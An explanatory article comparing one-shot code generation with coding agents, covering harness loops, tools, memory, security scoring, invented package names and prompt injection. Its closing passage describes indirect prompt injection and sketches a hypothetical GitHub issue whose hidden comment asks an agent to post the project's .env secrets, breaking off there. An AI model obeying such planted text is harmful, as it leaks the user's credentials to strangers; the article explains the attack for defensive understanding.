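# One-shot code generation and coding agents: how they differ and what the difference means for security

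## What counts as one-shot generation and what counts as an agent

Programmers get code from language models in two main ways. In one-shot generation, they describe what they want, and the model returns code in a single reply without running it. In agentic coding, ordinary software calls the model repeatedly, carries out the file reads and commands it requests, and feeds back the results until the model reports that the task is complete. This loop gives the system a chance to find and fix its own mistakes. It also lets a model that reads other people's text act on a computer, which creates a risk of prompt injection, where the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

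A language model is a program that estimates how a text continues. It works in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, write the estimate as P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. To produce a program, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can yield different programs. The starting text, called the prompt, may contain a one-line request or many pages of existing code. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account in one call. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists windows of 128,000 to one million tokens for the coding models of 2025.

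### From a single reply to an agent

A one-shot generator is a language model that receives one prompt and returns code in one reply, without running anything or seeing a result. The standard way of testing such a system goes back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They introduced Codex, a model from the company OpenAI with extra training on public code, and wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, since the training data already held solutions to many published ones. Each prompt gave the name and arguments of a function and a short description of its purpose. Codex wrote the body. Unit tests, short programs that check a function's behaviour on known inputs, then decided whether the answer counted. With one sample per problem Codex solved 28.8%. (The name has since moved across the divide: OpenAI's *Evaluating large language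 models trained on code* (2021), the web page for the paper, carries a note of May 2025 on the launch of Codex, "a cloud-based software engineering agent".)

Repeated sampling sends the same prompt many times and keeps one of the answers. With 100 samples per problem, Codex produced at least one correct function for 70.2% of the problems. Someone still has to pick out a correct function, and success depends heavily on the method used. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when they chose using the unit tests. Most of the gain therefore came from checking whether the answers were correct. The paper presents repeated sampling as an approximation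 to the way programmers try things and fix bugs, but the approximation is loose because each sample is generated without any information about earlier failures.

In a fixed workflow, one model call builds on another, but the programmer sets the order in advance (write, review, fix). A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next step until it judges the task done or something stops it. The table compares all four arrangements on one small task, writing a function that returns a user's uploaded file by name.

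| Arrangement | What happens | Who decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot generator | The model returns one function. | Nobody; there is no next step. |
| Repeated sampling | The model answers the same prompt many times and a script keeps one function. | The programmer, who fixes the number of samples and the rule for choosing. |
| Fixed workflow | One call writes the function, a second criticises it, a third revises it. | The programmer, who fixes the order of the calls. |
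| Coding agent | The model looks through the project for the upload folder, writes the function, runs the tests, and edits or stops. | The model, within the limits that the surrounding software enforces. |

A model that receives retrieved code or reasons at length before answering is still a one-shot generator if software fixes its input beforehand and nothing from outside reaches it while it writes. For example, *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), a security benchmark built from real C and C++ projects, gave each of its "standalone" models the five functions from the project that a search program ranked as most relevant, and some of those models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A person who pastes an error message into a chat window and asks for a fix is running the loop by hand. This is close to what Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in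 *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding*, call vibe coding, in which the human prompts, tests and corrects, and so decides what happens next.

### Where the definitions disagree

In a blog note titled *Building effective agents*, Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. He recommends Anthropic's guide of the same title as an exception. The guide distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the process. Workflows follow "predefined code paths", while in agents the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so in its vocabulary a fixed workflow is agentic without being an agent.

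Two studies of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, emphasize tools more. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools, and aims to complete a given goal. Its companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), names autonomy as the key characteristic of agents and tool access as a key difference from older coding assistants. Those assistants complete a line or block of code from context that the code editor computed beforehand, while an agent can search for the context it needs.

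The surveys of 2025 define agents more broadly. Dong and colleagues contrast a bare model's single, passive response with agents that plan, remember, use tools and reflect. But their agents include Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and AgentCoder, a three-stage pipeline with a programmer, a test designer and a test executor. Anthropic would class both as workflows, since the model doesn't choose the next step in either. Self-Refine also falls outside the GitHub studies' definition, because it needs no tools. AgentCoder is harder to classify under that definition. It runs tests, but the pipeline calls for them, whereas the studies describe a loop in which the model itself requests each tool.

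Wang and colleagues excluded studies that dealt only with traditional code completion, but their taxonomy includes the classic GitHub Copilot, a completion tool, and places it at the "reactive", "single-turn" and "static" ends of its scales of agent behaviour. Sapkota and colleagues focus instead on the developer's role. In agentic coding, the developer sets goals and reviews outcomes, and the system executes and tests in between.

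Because of these disagreements, a finding that "agents" write better code than plain models may rest on pipelines in which the model never chose a step. For code quality, the source of the feedback could matter more than who chooses the steps, since a pipeline and an agent that both run tests may both benefit from the results. For security, it is better to separate systems by whether the model chooses the steps. The programmer of a fixed workflow can list the possible kinds of step before the program starts, but nobody can do this for an agent with access to a command line.

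### Five properties, each a matter of degree

Behind the rival definitions stand five properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: planning, tools, memory, feedback and autonomy.

Planning means breaking a task into steps before or during the work. A system can do a simple version of this without a loop. Dong and colleagues describe Self-Planning, in which the model first lists the solution steps and then writes code that follows them. Other systems explore several plans at once, or change the plan when a piece of code fails. Systems also differ in the tools they can use. Some have none, some have a restricted set such as file search and a test runner, and some can run arbitrary shell commands, which are typed instructions that operate a computer directly.

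The context window serves as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, systems store notes or past results outside the model and load them when needed. Many projects now contain guidance files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describe the project's conventions. The software around the model adds these files to the model's input in later sessions. Robbes and colleagues note that agents sometimes write these files themselves.

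Feedback is either self-review or external. In self-review, the model or another copy of it judges the code it wrote. External feedback brings in information from outside the model, such as a compiler error, a failed test or a warning from a security scanner. Self-Refine uses only self-review. AutoSafeCoder, another system in Dong and colleagues' survey, uses external feedback. It sends code to a program that scans it for flaws and to a fuzzer, which runs it on large numbers of unusual inputs, and then has the model revise the code.

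Autonomy is an agent's freedom to act without asking, and developers often set it separately for each tool. The companion paper by Robbes and colleagues describes permissions that allow every use of a tool, require approval for each use, or forbid the tool. So the same agent can work under close supervision in one project and submit a finished change unattended in another.

The five properties can vary independently. AutoSafeCoder gets rich external feedback but has little freedom over its steps, while an agent that must ask permission before every command has powerful tools but little autonomy. Comparisons between a plain model and an agent usually change several properties at once. In the SecRepoBench tests, for example, the standalone models received five functions and answered, while the agents could explore the whole project with tools. A gap between their scores could come from better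 context, feedback, extra attempts, or some mixture of these.

### The upload function and its likely flaw

The function that returns an uploaded file takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
import os

UPLOADS = "/srv/uploads"

def get_upload(name):
    with open(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

A request for `report.pdf` returns the report, but a request for `../../etc/passwd` returns a system file, because each `..` moves up one folder and the combined path leads out of the upload folder. This flaw, called path traversal, lets a user reach a file they should never see by crafting its name. A safe version works out the full path first and refuses the request if the result lies outside the folder. Security researchers classify path traversal as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of software weakness.

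Ordinary functional tests do not reveal the problem. A typical test stores a file, asks for it by name and compares the contents. Another asks for a missing file and expects an error. The function above passes both. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 CWE types. One very similar task is to return an image that the user requests from a folder. The functional test accepts either `send_from_directory` or `send_file`, two functions from Flask, a Python library for websites, but only the first is safe here. A security test has to imitate an attack. It could place a file outside the folder, request it with a crafted name, and fail the program if the contents come back.

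### How researchers score the code

The basic measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes the functional tests. Chen and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Kulal and others and gave it a more reliable estimator. For each problem they generated n samples (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k samples, drawn at random from the n without putting any back, all fail. The final score is the average over all problems.

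Suppose a model writes the upload function five times. Three versions return the right file, but only one of them also rejects crafted names. The other two stop with an error on every request. So n = 5 and c = 3, and pass@1 = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. For k = 2, only one of the ten possible pairs has two failures, so pass@2 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.6)², gives 0.84, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

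None of this measures security, and a separate security score is also misleading. The two broken functions leak nothing, so they count as secure along with the one good function. The security rate is therefore 3 out of 5, again 0.6, although a developer could safely use only one of the five. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed secure-pass@k, which keeps the formula but replaces c with the number of samples that pass both the functional and the security tests. The upload example scores 0.2 on secure-pass@1 and 0.4 on secure-pass@2. A related measure, secure@k_pass, includes only samples that work, and for k = 1 it is one in three.

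Requiring code to work as well as be secure can lower a model's score substantially. Fu and colleagues re-examined a model that other researchers had trained specifically to write secure code. It scored 71.91% on the older security rate, which excludes duplicates and programs that do not compile, but only 29.14% on secure-pass@1, which also requires the code to work. In one case the model had written only comments, which contain no vulnerability but do nothing. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a strict joint measure hides partial progress, since a program that passes nine out of ten functional tests scores the same as an empty one. The paper still uses the joint measure for its main result, but also reports a graded score.

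SecRepoBench reports all three figures for a recent model, GPT-5. Working as a one-shot generator on the benchmark's 318 tasks, GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 54.1% and passed the security test on 61.3%, but its secure-pass@1 was 39.3%, so roughly 27% of the code that worked was vulnerable. "Secure" in such figures means only that the code passed a particular check, and it may still contain weaknesses that the check does not cover. SecRepoBench runs an input known to crash the project when the original flaw is present, and counts the code as secure if nothing crashes. CodeGuard+, according to *SEEK* (2026), relies on CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns of known flaws.

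The names of these measures also vary between papers. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls the joint measure Func-Sec@k. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) uses "Secure-Pass@1" for the share of programs that pass the security tests, whether or not they work. By that definition, the five upload functions would score 0.6 instead of 0.2.

For a coding agent, one attempt is one complete run, however many model calls and test runs it contains. A pass@1 comparison therefore compares a single reply with a process that may have taken far more time and money. An agent that can run suitable tests can also discard failing versions within one attempt, which is part of what Chen and colleagues needed 100 samples and a set of unit tests to do. If those tests check only that the right file comes back, they give the agent no reason to discard the version of the upload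 function that leaks.

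## How each system produces code, step by step

A one-shot generator draws a whole program y from the distribution p(y | x), where x is the full prompt, including the request, any instructions, and any code retrieved beforehand. Each token can depend only on x and the tokens already written, and the model's own tokens contain no new information about the project or how the code behaves when it runs. If x omits the name of the project's upload folder, the model can only guess a plausible name, and if the guess is wrong, nothing during generation can reveal it. Long reasoning before the answer may help the model use x better, but it adds no new facts.

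Retrieval puts more facts into x, but the search program has to choose them before any code exists. If the answer needs a function that the search did not return, the program does not search again.

### The agent loop

An agent makes many draws instead of one, and new information arrives between them. The software that arranges this is the harness: it builds the model's input, carries out the model's requests, keeps the history and enforces limits. Its core fits in a few lines:

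```text
history = system prompt + task + project instructions
repeat until a limit is reached:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finish":
        return the final answer
    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the harness places before the user's request. An action is usually a tool call, a structured request such as "read the file `config.py`". In symbols, the model draws its action at step t from

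a_t ~ p(a | h_t),

the harness runs the action and obtains a result o_t, and the history grows to

h_(t+1) = h_t + (a_t, o_t).

Each pass through the loop is a one-shot draw, often from the same model that a one-shot generator would use. Unlike a one-shot generator, the agent then receives o_t from the file system, a compiler or a test run, so its next draw depends on facts that the original prompt did not contain. The full record of actions and results is the agent's trajectory.

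The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must rebuild and resend the relevant history before every request (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent.

The loop comes from ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced for language models in general. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, requests an action, reads the result and then reasons again. Two studies of source code show that the pattern is widely used. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) covers 13 open-source systems, seven of which use a sequential ReAct loop as their main structure. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI,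 Google and Mistral, and finds some variant of ReAct in all of them.

The loop takes very little code. In Ark, a small teaching agent built by Valente, the loop is 18 lines of Python, the system prompt is 33 lines, and the file that repairs, checks and applies the model's edits is 346 lines. Much of the supporting code deals with imperfect replies. Every reply must name one action and its input in a fixed format. When a reply breaks the format, Ark sends the model a correction and tries once more before giving up. mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline with about 100 lines of core code, has reported scores on SWE-bench Verified (500 real GitHub issues that people have checked) in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues caution that these scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. They attribute most of the extra code in the large systems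 to safety, extensibility and the user interface rather than task completion.

In nine of Rombaut's 13 systems, the model chooses the tools and directs the exploration, but some systems that people call agents give the model less control. Agentless is a fixed workflow whose scripts locate the relevant code, generate 20 candidate edits by default, and pick one by majority vote. With Aider, the user selects the files and starts each round of editing, then the harness runs its checks and sends any errors back to the model. Moatless Tools can go beyond a simple loop by exploring several possible next steps as branches of a tree, scoring them, and returning to the promising ones.

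### Both systems on the upload function

Suppose a project stores the path of its upload folder in `config.py` under the name `UPLOAD_DIR`. Its tests expect a missing file to raise the project's own error, `UploadNotFound`. A developer asks for a function `get_upload(name)` that returns a user's uploaded file.

The one-shot generator receives that request and perhaps a few retrieved snippets. If the snippets include neither the settings nor the tests, the model writes code like the earlier example, with an invented folder, `/srv/uploads`, and Python's ordinary `FileNotFoundError`. The developer discovers both mistakes later. The model could have avoided them if the prompt had included the right snippets.

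An agent might proceed as follows.

| Step | Action | What the result adds to the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | The names `config.py`, `uploads.py`, `errors.py` and `tests/test_uploads.py` |
| 2 | Search for "upload" | `UPLOAD_DIR` in the settings, and an existing function `save_upload` |
| 3 | Read `uploads.py` | How `save_upload` builds its paths |
| 4 | Add `get_upload` to `uploads.py` | Confirmation of the edit, and no syntax errors |
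| 5 | Run the tests | One failure: expected `UploadNotFound`, got `FileNotFoundError` |
| 6 | Read `errors.py` | The definition of `UploadNotFound` |
| 7 | Edit `get_upload` to raise that error | Confirmation of the edit |
| 8 | Run the tests again | All tests pass |
| 9 | Finish | Nothing further |

The agent found the folder by searching and learned the correct error from a failed test, since neither was in its first prompt. But if the function joins the folder and the name without checking the resulting path, it still has the path traversal flaw, and nothing in the table shows it. The model may add the check anyway because it learned about path traversal in training, and a one-shot generator may do the same.

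How closely a real run resembles this one depends on the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes that a harness needs a loop, tools, context management, and guardrails that act while the agent runs. It does not list a separate planner or an automatic checker as necessary. Some harnesses include them, while others leave planning and checking to the model.

### Planning

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, distinguish explicit from implicit planning. An explicit plan is text that the model writes before it acts. Implicit planning is how a harness shapes the work turn by turn: how finely it divides the task, when the work moves from searching to editing, and what happens after a failure. Claude Code and OpenCode offer a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning across its loop, and mini-SWE-agent has no planning structure. All four still run a similar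 ReAct-style loop.

A plan that the model writes once can go out of date, and it ends up further back in the history as the run continues. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness that avoids both problems. On the first turn, it reminds the model to write a plan, which the model can later revise with a tool called `update_plan`. The harness keeps the current version outside the history and attaches it to the model's input on every turn. Old versions therefore don't accumulate, and shortening the history cannot delete the plan.

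For the upload function, the plan might begin as "find the upload folder, write the function, run the tests". After the failure at step 5, the model could add "use the project's own error class". The plan is only text, and nothing in this mechanism forces the model's next action to follow it. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the stored plan raised the weakest model's success rate, but for stronger models it mainly reduced cost.

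Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's harness, does enforce part of its planning phase. In plan mode, the model can write only to a plan file, and it must call the `exit_plan_mode` tool to request a review before it can edit code again.

### Tools

A harness can offer typed tools, each with a name and a fixed set of arguments, or a command shell that accepts any instruction as text. The edit at step 7 could use either. With a typed tool, the model calls `edit_file` with the path, the exact text to replace and the new text. With a shell, it might send `sed -i 's/FileNotFoundError/UploadNotFound/' uploads.py`, which makes the same replacement using a standard text-processing program.

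Because the typed call names the file to be changed, the harness can apply rules before making the edit. In the design by Fan and colleagues, the harness rejects any path that leads out of the project folder, including through links. It blocks edits to files that the model has not yet read. It also compares a fingerprint of the file's contents with that of the version the model read, to detect whether something else has changed the file since. After an edit to a Python file, it runs a quick check and adds any errors to the result.

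A shell command is harder to judge in advance, because a short line can start another program that changes many files. It is also more flexible, because one command can search, edit and test in a single turn, and the model can use any program installed on the machine. In mini-SWE-agent, the shell is the only tool. Each command starts in a new shell, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next, and the system prompt includes an instruction to repeat such settings every time. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the better interface depended on the model and the task.

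Rombaut counted between zero and 37 tools per system, but the tool count is a poor measure of what a system can do. Every system in which the model directs the work could read, search, edit and execute, whether through one shell or dozens of specialised tools. Aider's count is zero because its model writes edits as formatted text, which the harness then applies.

Harnesses also differ in how the model finds code. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied searches code with vector embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. They use methods such as text search, file-name patterns and the parsed structure of the code. In Rombaut's sample, one system, Moatless Tools, did use embedding search. The loop makes even plain text search more effective, because the model can read the matches and try a different word,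 whereas retrieval before one-shot generation runs only once.

Some apparent rules exist only as text in the prompt. Unlike rules that the harness checks on every call, they hold only when the model follows them. For example, the description of OpenCode's edit tool includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for the code behind this warning and found none.

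### Memory

The history of the current run is the agent's working memory. At step 7 in the example, the model can use the error message from step 5 only because the harness sent it again. With every request, Ark also sends the project's guidance file, `AGENTS.md`, which can include the commands for building and testing the project.

Rombaut found several ways that agents keep information between sessions. Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, gives the model a tool for writing new rules for later sessions. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, runs a background process that extracts useful facts from past sessions, merges them and discards old ones. OpenCode saves whole sessions in a database so users can resume them. Five of the 13 systems keep no memory between sessions, and four of those five exist mainly to run benchmarks, where each task is separate.

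Within a single run, the history can outgrow the context window. mini-SWE-agent does nothing about this and stops with an error. All five harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compact their history instead, though they store it in different ways. The main techniques are these:

- Dropping removes the text of an old tool result and leaves a short placeholder. It costs almost nothing, but the detail is gone unless the model runs the tool again.
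- Storing for recall also leaves a placeholder, but keeps the original in a file that the model can request by its number.
- Summarising asks a model to condense older messages into a few paragraphs. This needs an extra model call and can lose exact names or error messages.

Fan and colleagues combined all three. Their harness always keeps the system prompt, the task and at least the last two turns word for word, and compacts only the messages in between. Once the history reaches 60% of the usable window, it replaces bulky old results with placeholders and stores the originals. If the history still fills 85% of the window, it has the model summarise the oldest remaining messages. The order matters because placeholders take less compute and often free enough space to make summarising unnecessary. Models rarely retrieved the stored originals.

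Other harnesses shorten the history differently. SWE-agent keeps the earliest and most recent results and drops the ones between. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, writes a summary and then makes another model call to check whether the summary lost anything important. Cline gives the model a tool it can call to request a summary when the history becomes unwieldy. Ark resends only the last four steps, with a list of the files the model has read and the searches it has made. By step 9 of the upload example, Ark would have dropped the text of `uploads.py` from step 3, but its list would still include the file.

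### Feedback

Different kinds of feedback reveal different mistakes. A syntax checker finds code that breaks the language's grammar. A compiler or type checker can find calls to functions that do not exist or that take different arguments. Tests check the code only on the inputs someone chose. A review by a person or another model call can raise any kind of problem, but it can also be wrong. Experiments have produced different results on how much it helps for a model to review its own code.

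A harness can wait for the model to request a check or run one automatically. Aider automatically checks the syntax after every edit, tries to compile the code and runs flake8, a program that looks for common mistakes in Python. It can also run the project's tests. If anything fails, Aider sends the model the errors and the surrounding lines of code, up to three times by default. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, checks when the model tries to finish. If the model has changed code and there is no fresh evidence that the code works, Hermes rejects the final answer and continues the run.

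A tool call provides feedback only if its result reflects what happened. Rombaut found that when Agentless uses Anthropic's models, it lets the model call an editing tool but answers every call with the same sentence saying that the edit succeeded. Agentless applies the edits afterwards, so the reply contains no information about whether they worked.

Real feedback can also mislead an agent when it covers too little. Valente tested Ark on ten small maintenance tasks and let it run the public tests, but kept a second set hidden. Ark solved eight tasks, though each ran only once, so the score could easily change. In both failures, the final code passed every public test. One task was to reject invalid orders, and Ark's code raised the wrong error when a customer record had no `id` field. In the other, Ark renamed a function and updated the visible test, but missed a file that still used the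 old name.

### Permissions and stopping rules

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* found that harnesses vary most in the part that enforces an agent's permissions. Codex CLI confines commands with the operating system's own isolation features. In the version that Rombaut read, it also has a second model rate the risk of a tool call from 0 to 100, and it blocks calls that score above 80. Aider relies on the user to supervise the edits. Ark works on a copy of the project, always runs the same test command, and asks the user before it applies a change.

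Prompts also influence autonomy, and they can change quickly. In April 2026, every prompt in Barbaste and colleagues' sample that mentioned git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, barred the model from saving a new version unless the user asked. By July, Mistral Vibe's prompt had replaced the ban with instructions on how to do so, and the newest Codex prompts no longer had any instructions about saving versions.

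An agent normally stops when the model gives a final answer instead of calling another tool. The model can do this too early or not at all, so harnesses also limit steps, time or money, and some check whether the agent is repeating itself. The table gives the default rules that Barbaste and colleagues found in seven harnesses. Their figures for Claude Code come from a copy of its source code that circulated in March 2026, and later versions may differ.

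| Harness | Tools offered | Limit on one run | Response to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1, a shell | Limits on steps, cost and time | Stops after repeated malformed replies |
| Pi | 7 | None | None |
| OpenCode | 17 | None | Asks the user after three identical calls |
| Codex CLI | 25–30 | None listed | None |
| Gemini CLI | More than 35 | 100 turns | Stops after five identical calls; a model also checks for loops after 30 turns |
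| Claude Code | 43 | None listed | None |
| Hermes | 69 | 90 steps | Warns after two identical failures |

The developers of Pi deliberately left these limits out and documented the choice. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, ran their experiments with a harness that reminds the model to try something else after five identical calls in a row, ends the run after eight identical failing calls, and allows at most 300 steps.

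### The cost of resending the history

Because the model is stateless, an agent pays for the same text many times. Suppose that the first call contains 5,000 tokens and that each turn adds 2,000 more, which include the model's action and its result. Call number k then has 5,000 + 2,000(k − 1) input tokens. Over 30 calls the total is

30 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 150,000 + 870,000 = 1,020,000.

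A one-shot generator with the same starting prompt reads 5,000 tokens, so the agent reads 204 times as many. The agent's last call alone contains 63,000 tokens. The input per call grows steadily, but the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Doubling the run to 60 turns would raise the total to 3.84 million tokens. SWE-Effi, an earlier study cited by Rombaut, named this growth the "token snowball" and found that failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

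Prompt caching reduces the cost considerably. Many providers can save their processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it when the next call begins with exactly the same text. In the example, only 63,000 tokens are new, and the other 957,000 repeat text from an earlier call. If we assume for illustration that a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the run's input would cost as much as 63,000 + 95,700 = 158,700 ordinary input tokens, or about 32 times as much as the one-shot prompt. This excludes the price of the model's output.

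Caching also changes which memory policy is cheapest. In this example, an agent that resends only its last four steps, as Ark does, sends at most 13,000 tokens per call and 370,000 in total, compared with 1.02 million for the full history. But from the sixth call on, the oldest step drops out each time, so only the first 5,000 tokens match the previous call. Over the whole run, the provider can reuse only 157,000 tokens and must process the other 213,000 afresh. At the same assumed discount, the short history costs as much as 228,700 full-price tokens, compared with 158,700 for the full history.

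Harness designers have adapted to this effect. SWE-agent can drop old results in batches, so the start of the prompt stays the same for several calls in a row. Claude Code puts the fixed part of its system prompt before the changing part. Barbaste and colleagues also found that Pi reports how much money each turn wasted on cache misses.

The size of the task matters as much as these techniques. Ark averaged 3,342 tokens and about seven tool calls on its ten tasks, all set in a very small project.

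### How repair offsets compounding errors

In return for the extra cost, the agent gets chances to correct itself. Suppose that a change requires 30 decisions, each of which is right 98% of the time, and that one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. A system that makes all 30 without any checks succeeds with probability

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

Now let feedback catch and repair 80% of the mistakes. The chance that a given decision remains wrong falls from 2% to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%, and the chance of success becomes

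0.996^30 ≈ 0.89.

More generally, with n decisions, an error rate of p per decision and a repair rate of r, the probability of success is (1 − p(1 − r))^n. Repair matters more as tasks get longer. With five decisions, the same repair rate raises success only from about 90% to 98%, which helps explain why an agent may help little with a short, self-contained function.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that every decision has the same error rate, and that repairs cause no new mistakes. Real runs violate the first assumption in particular. A model that misreads the request at the start may make ten wrong decisions for the same reason, and write tests based on the same misreading. Rombaut cites Bouzenia and Pradel's study of three agents, in which failing runs tended to repeat the same actions without adapting. If mistakes cluster like this, more runs contain no mistakes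 than the formula suggests, but the runs that go wrong are harder to fix.

The repair rate also differs between kinds of mistake. In the upload example, the tests would almost certainly reveal a wrong folder, so r is close to 1 for that mistake. They would not detect the missing path check, so r is 0 for that mistake unless the model finds it without them. An average of 80% may therefore mean that the agent always repairs four kinds of mistake and never repairs a fifth. In that case, more rounds of the same tests would not raise the 89%, and all the remaining failures would be ones the tests cannot detect.

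## What the design alone implies for security

Both systems can write a `get_upload` that lacks the path check, and ordinary tests miss the flaw. Most of the security difference comes from who can put text into the model's input and what the model's output can do before a person reads it.

With a one-shot generator, the developer assembles the input and the output is only text. A leaking `get_upload` can do harm only after someone adds it to a running website. The main risks are therefore flawed code and invented package names.

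### Invented package names

A package is code that programmers publish for others to reuse. Python packages are available from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry. A short command downloads and installs a package, and installing it can run its author's code immediately.

A model writes package names token by token, and sometimes a plausible name belongs to no package. Suppose the reply to the upload request imports a nonexistent library for safe file paths. Normally the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malware under them. The next developer who installs the package the model suggests then installs the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name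 "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples with 16 models and checked whether the packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. The attack only works if the names recur, and many do. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when the team took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, 43% of the names came back every time.

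Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from four companies the same prompts and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models, though registry rules prevent attackers from registering some of the names. Very small models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models, some of them very small.

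Churilov found that only 25 of 2,282 invented package names, about 1%, were registered as real packages within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. It is unclear why most of the others were registered, since researchers also reserve such names to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

An agent can run the installation itself, which gives it feedback that a one-shot generator lacks. If the model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the model can look for a real package. If an attacker has registered the name, the malware may run before anyone has read the command, and the successful installation doesn't reveal the error. For the same reason, Spracklen and colleagues reject simple checks against a list of known packages. An agent that searches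 for packages before choosing one may invent fewer names, but neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov tested agents.

### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as bug reports, web pages and package documentation. It usually works with the user's access rights, and it can act before anyone has read its output. These conditions make prompt injection dangerous.

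Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command.

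*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. The model only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. In the notation of the agent loop, anyone who wrote a file that the agent has read has written part of the history h_t, and p(a | h_t) has no separate place for instructions the model should follow.

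Developers can mark outside text as data, and companies can train models to give it less weight than the user's instructions. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but neither fully prevents it. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

Until 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that attackers can instead place instructions in material that someone else's model is likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they built with GPT-4. They compared processing untrusted text with running untrusted code, because the text can determine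 which tools the application calls. In some attacks, the injected text stated only a goal, and the model worked out the steps.

These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. They also show that one-shot use is vulnerable. Greshake and colleagues describe instructions hidden in imported code that a completion tool reads, and in text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) limits the attack surface of early completion tools to poisoned training data and manipulated output, which seems too simple given these examples.

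### An instruction hidden in an issue

Suppose the upload project is public on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue, which is a bug report or request. A stranger reports that `get_upload` fails when a file name contains a space. The report also contains an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but the agent's tool returns with the rest of the text. In the comment, the stranger claims that the fix requires the deployment settings and asks for the contents of `.env` in the description of the proposed change. Many projects keep passwords and access keys in that file.

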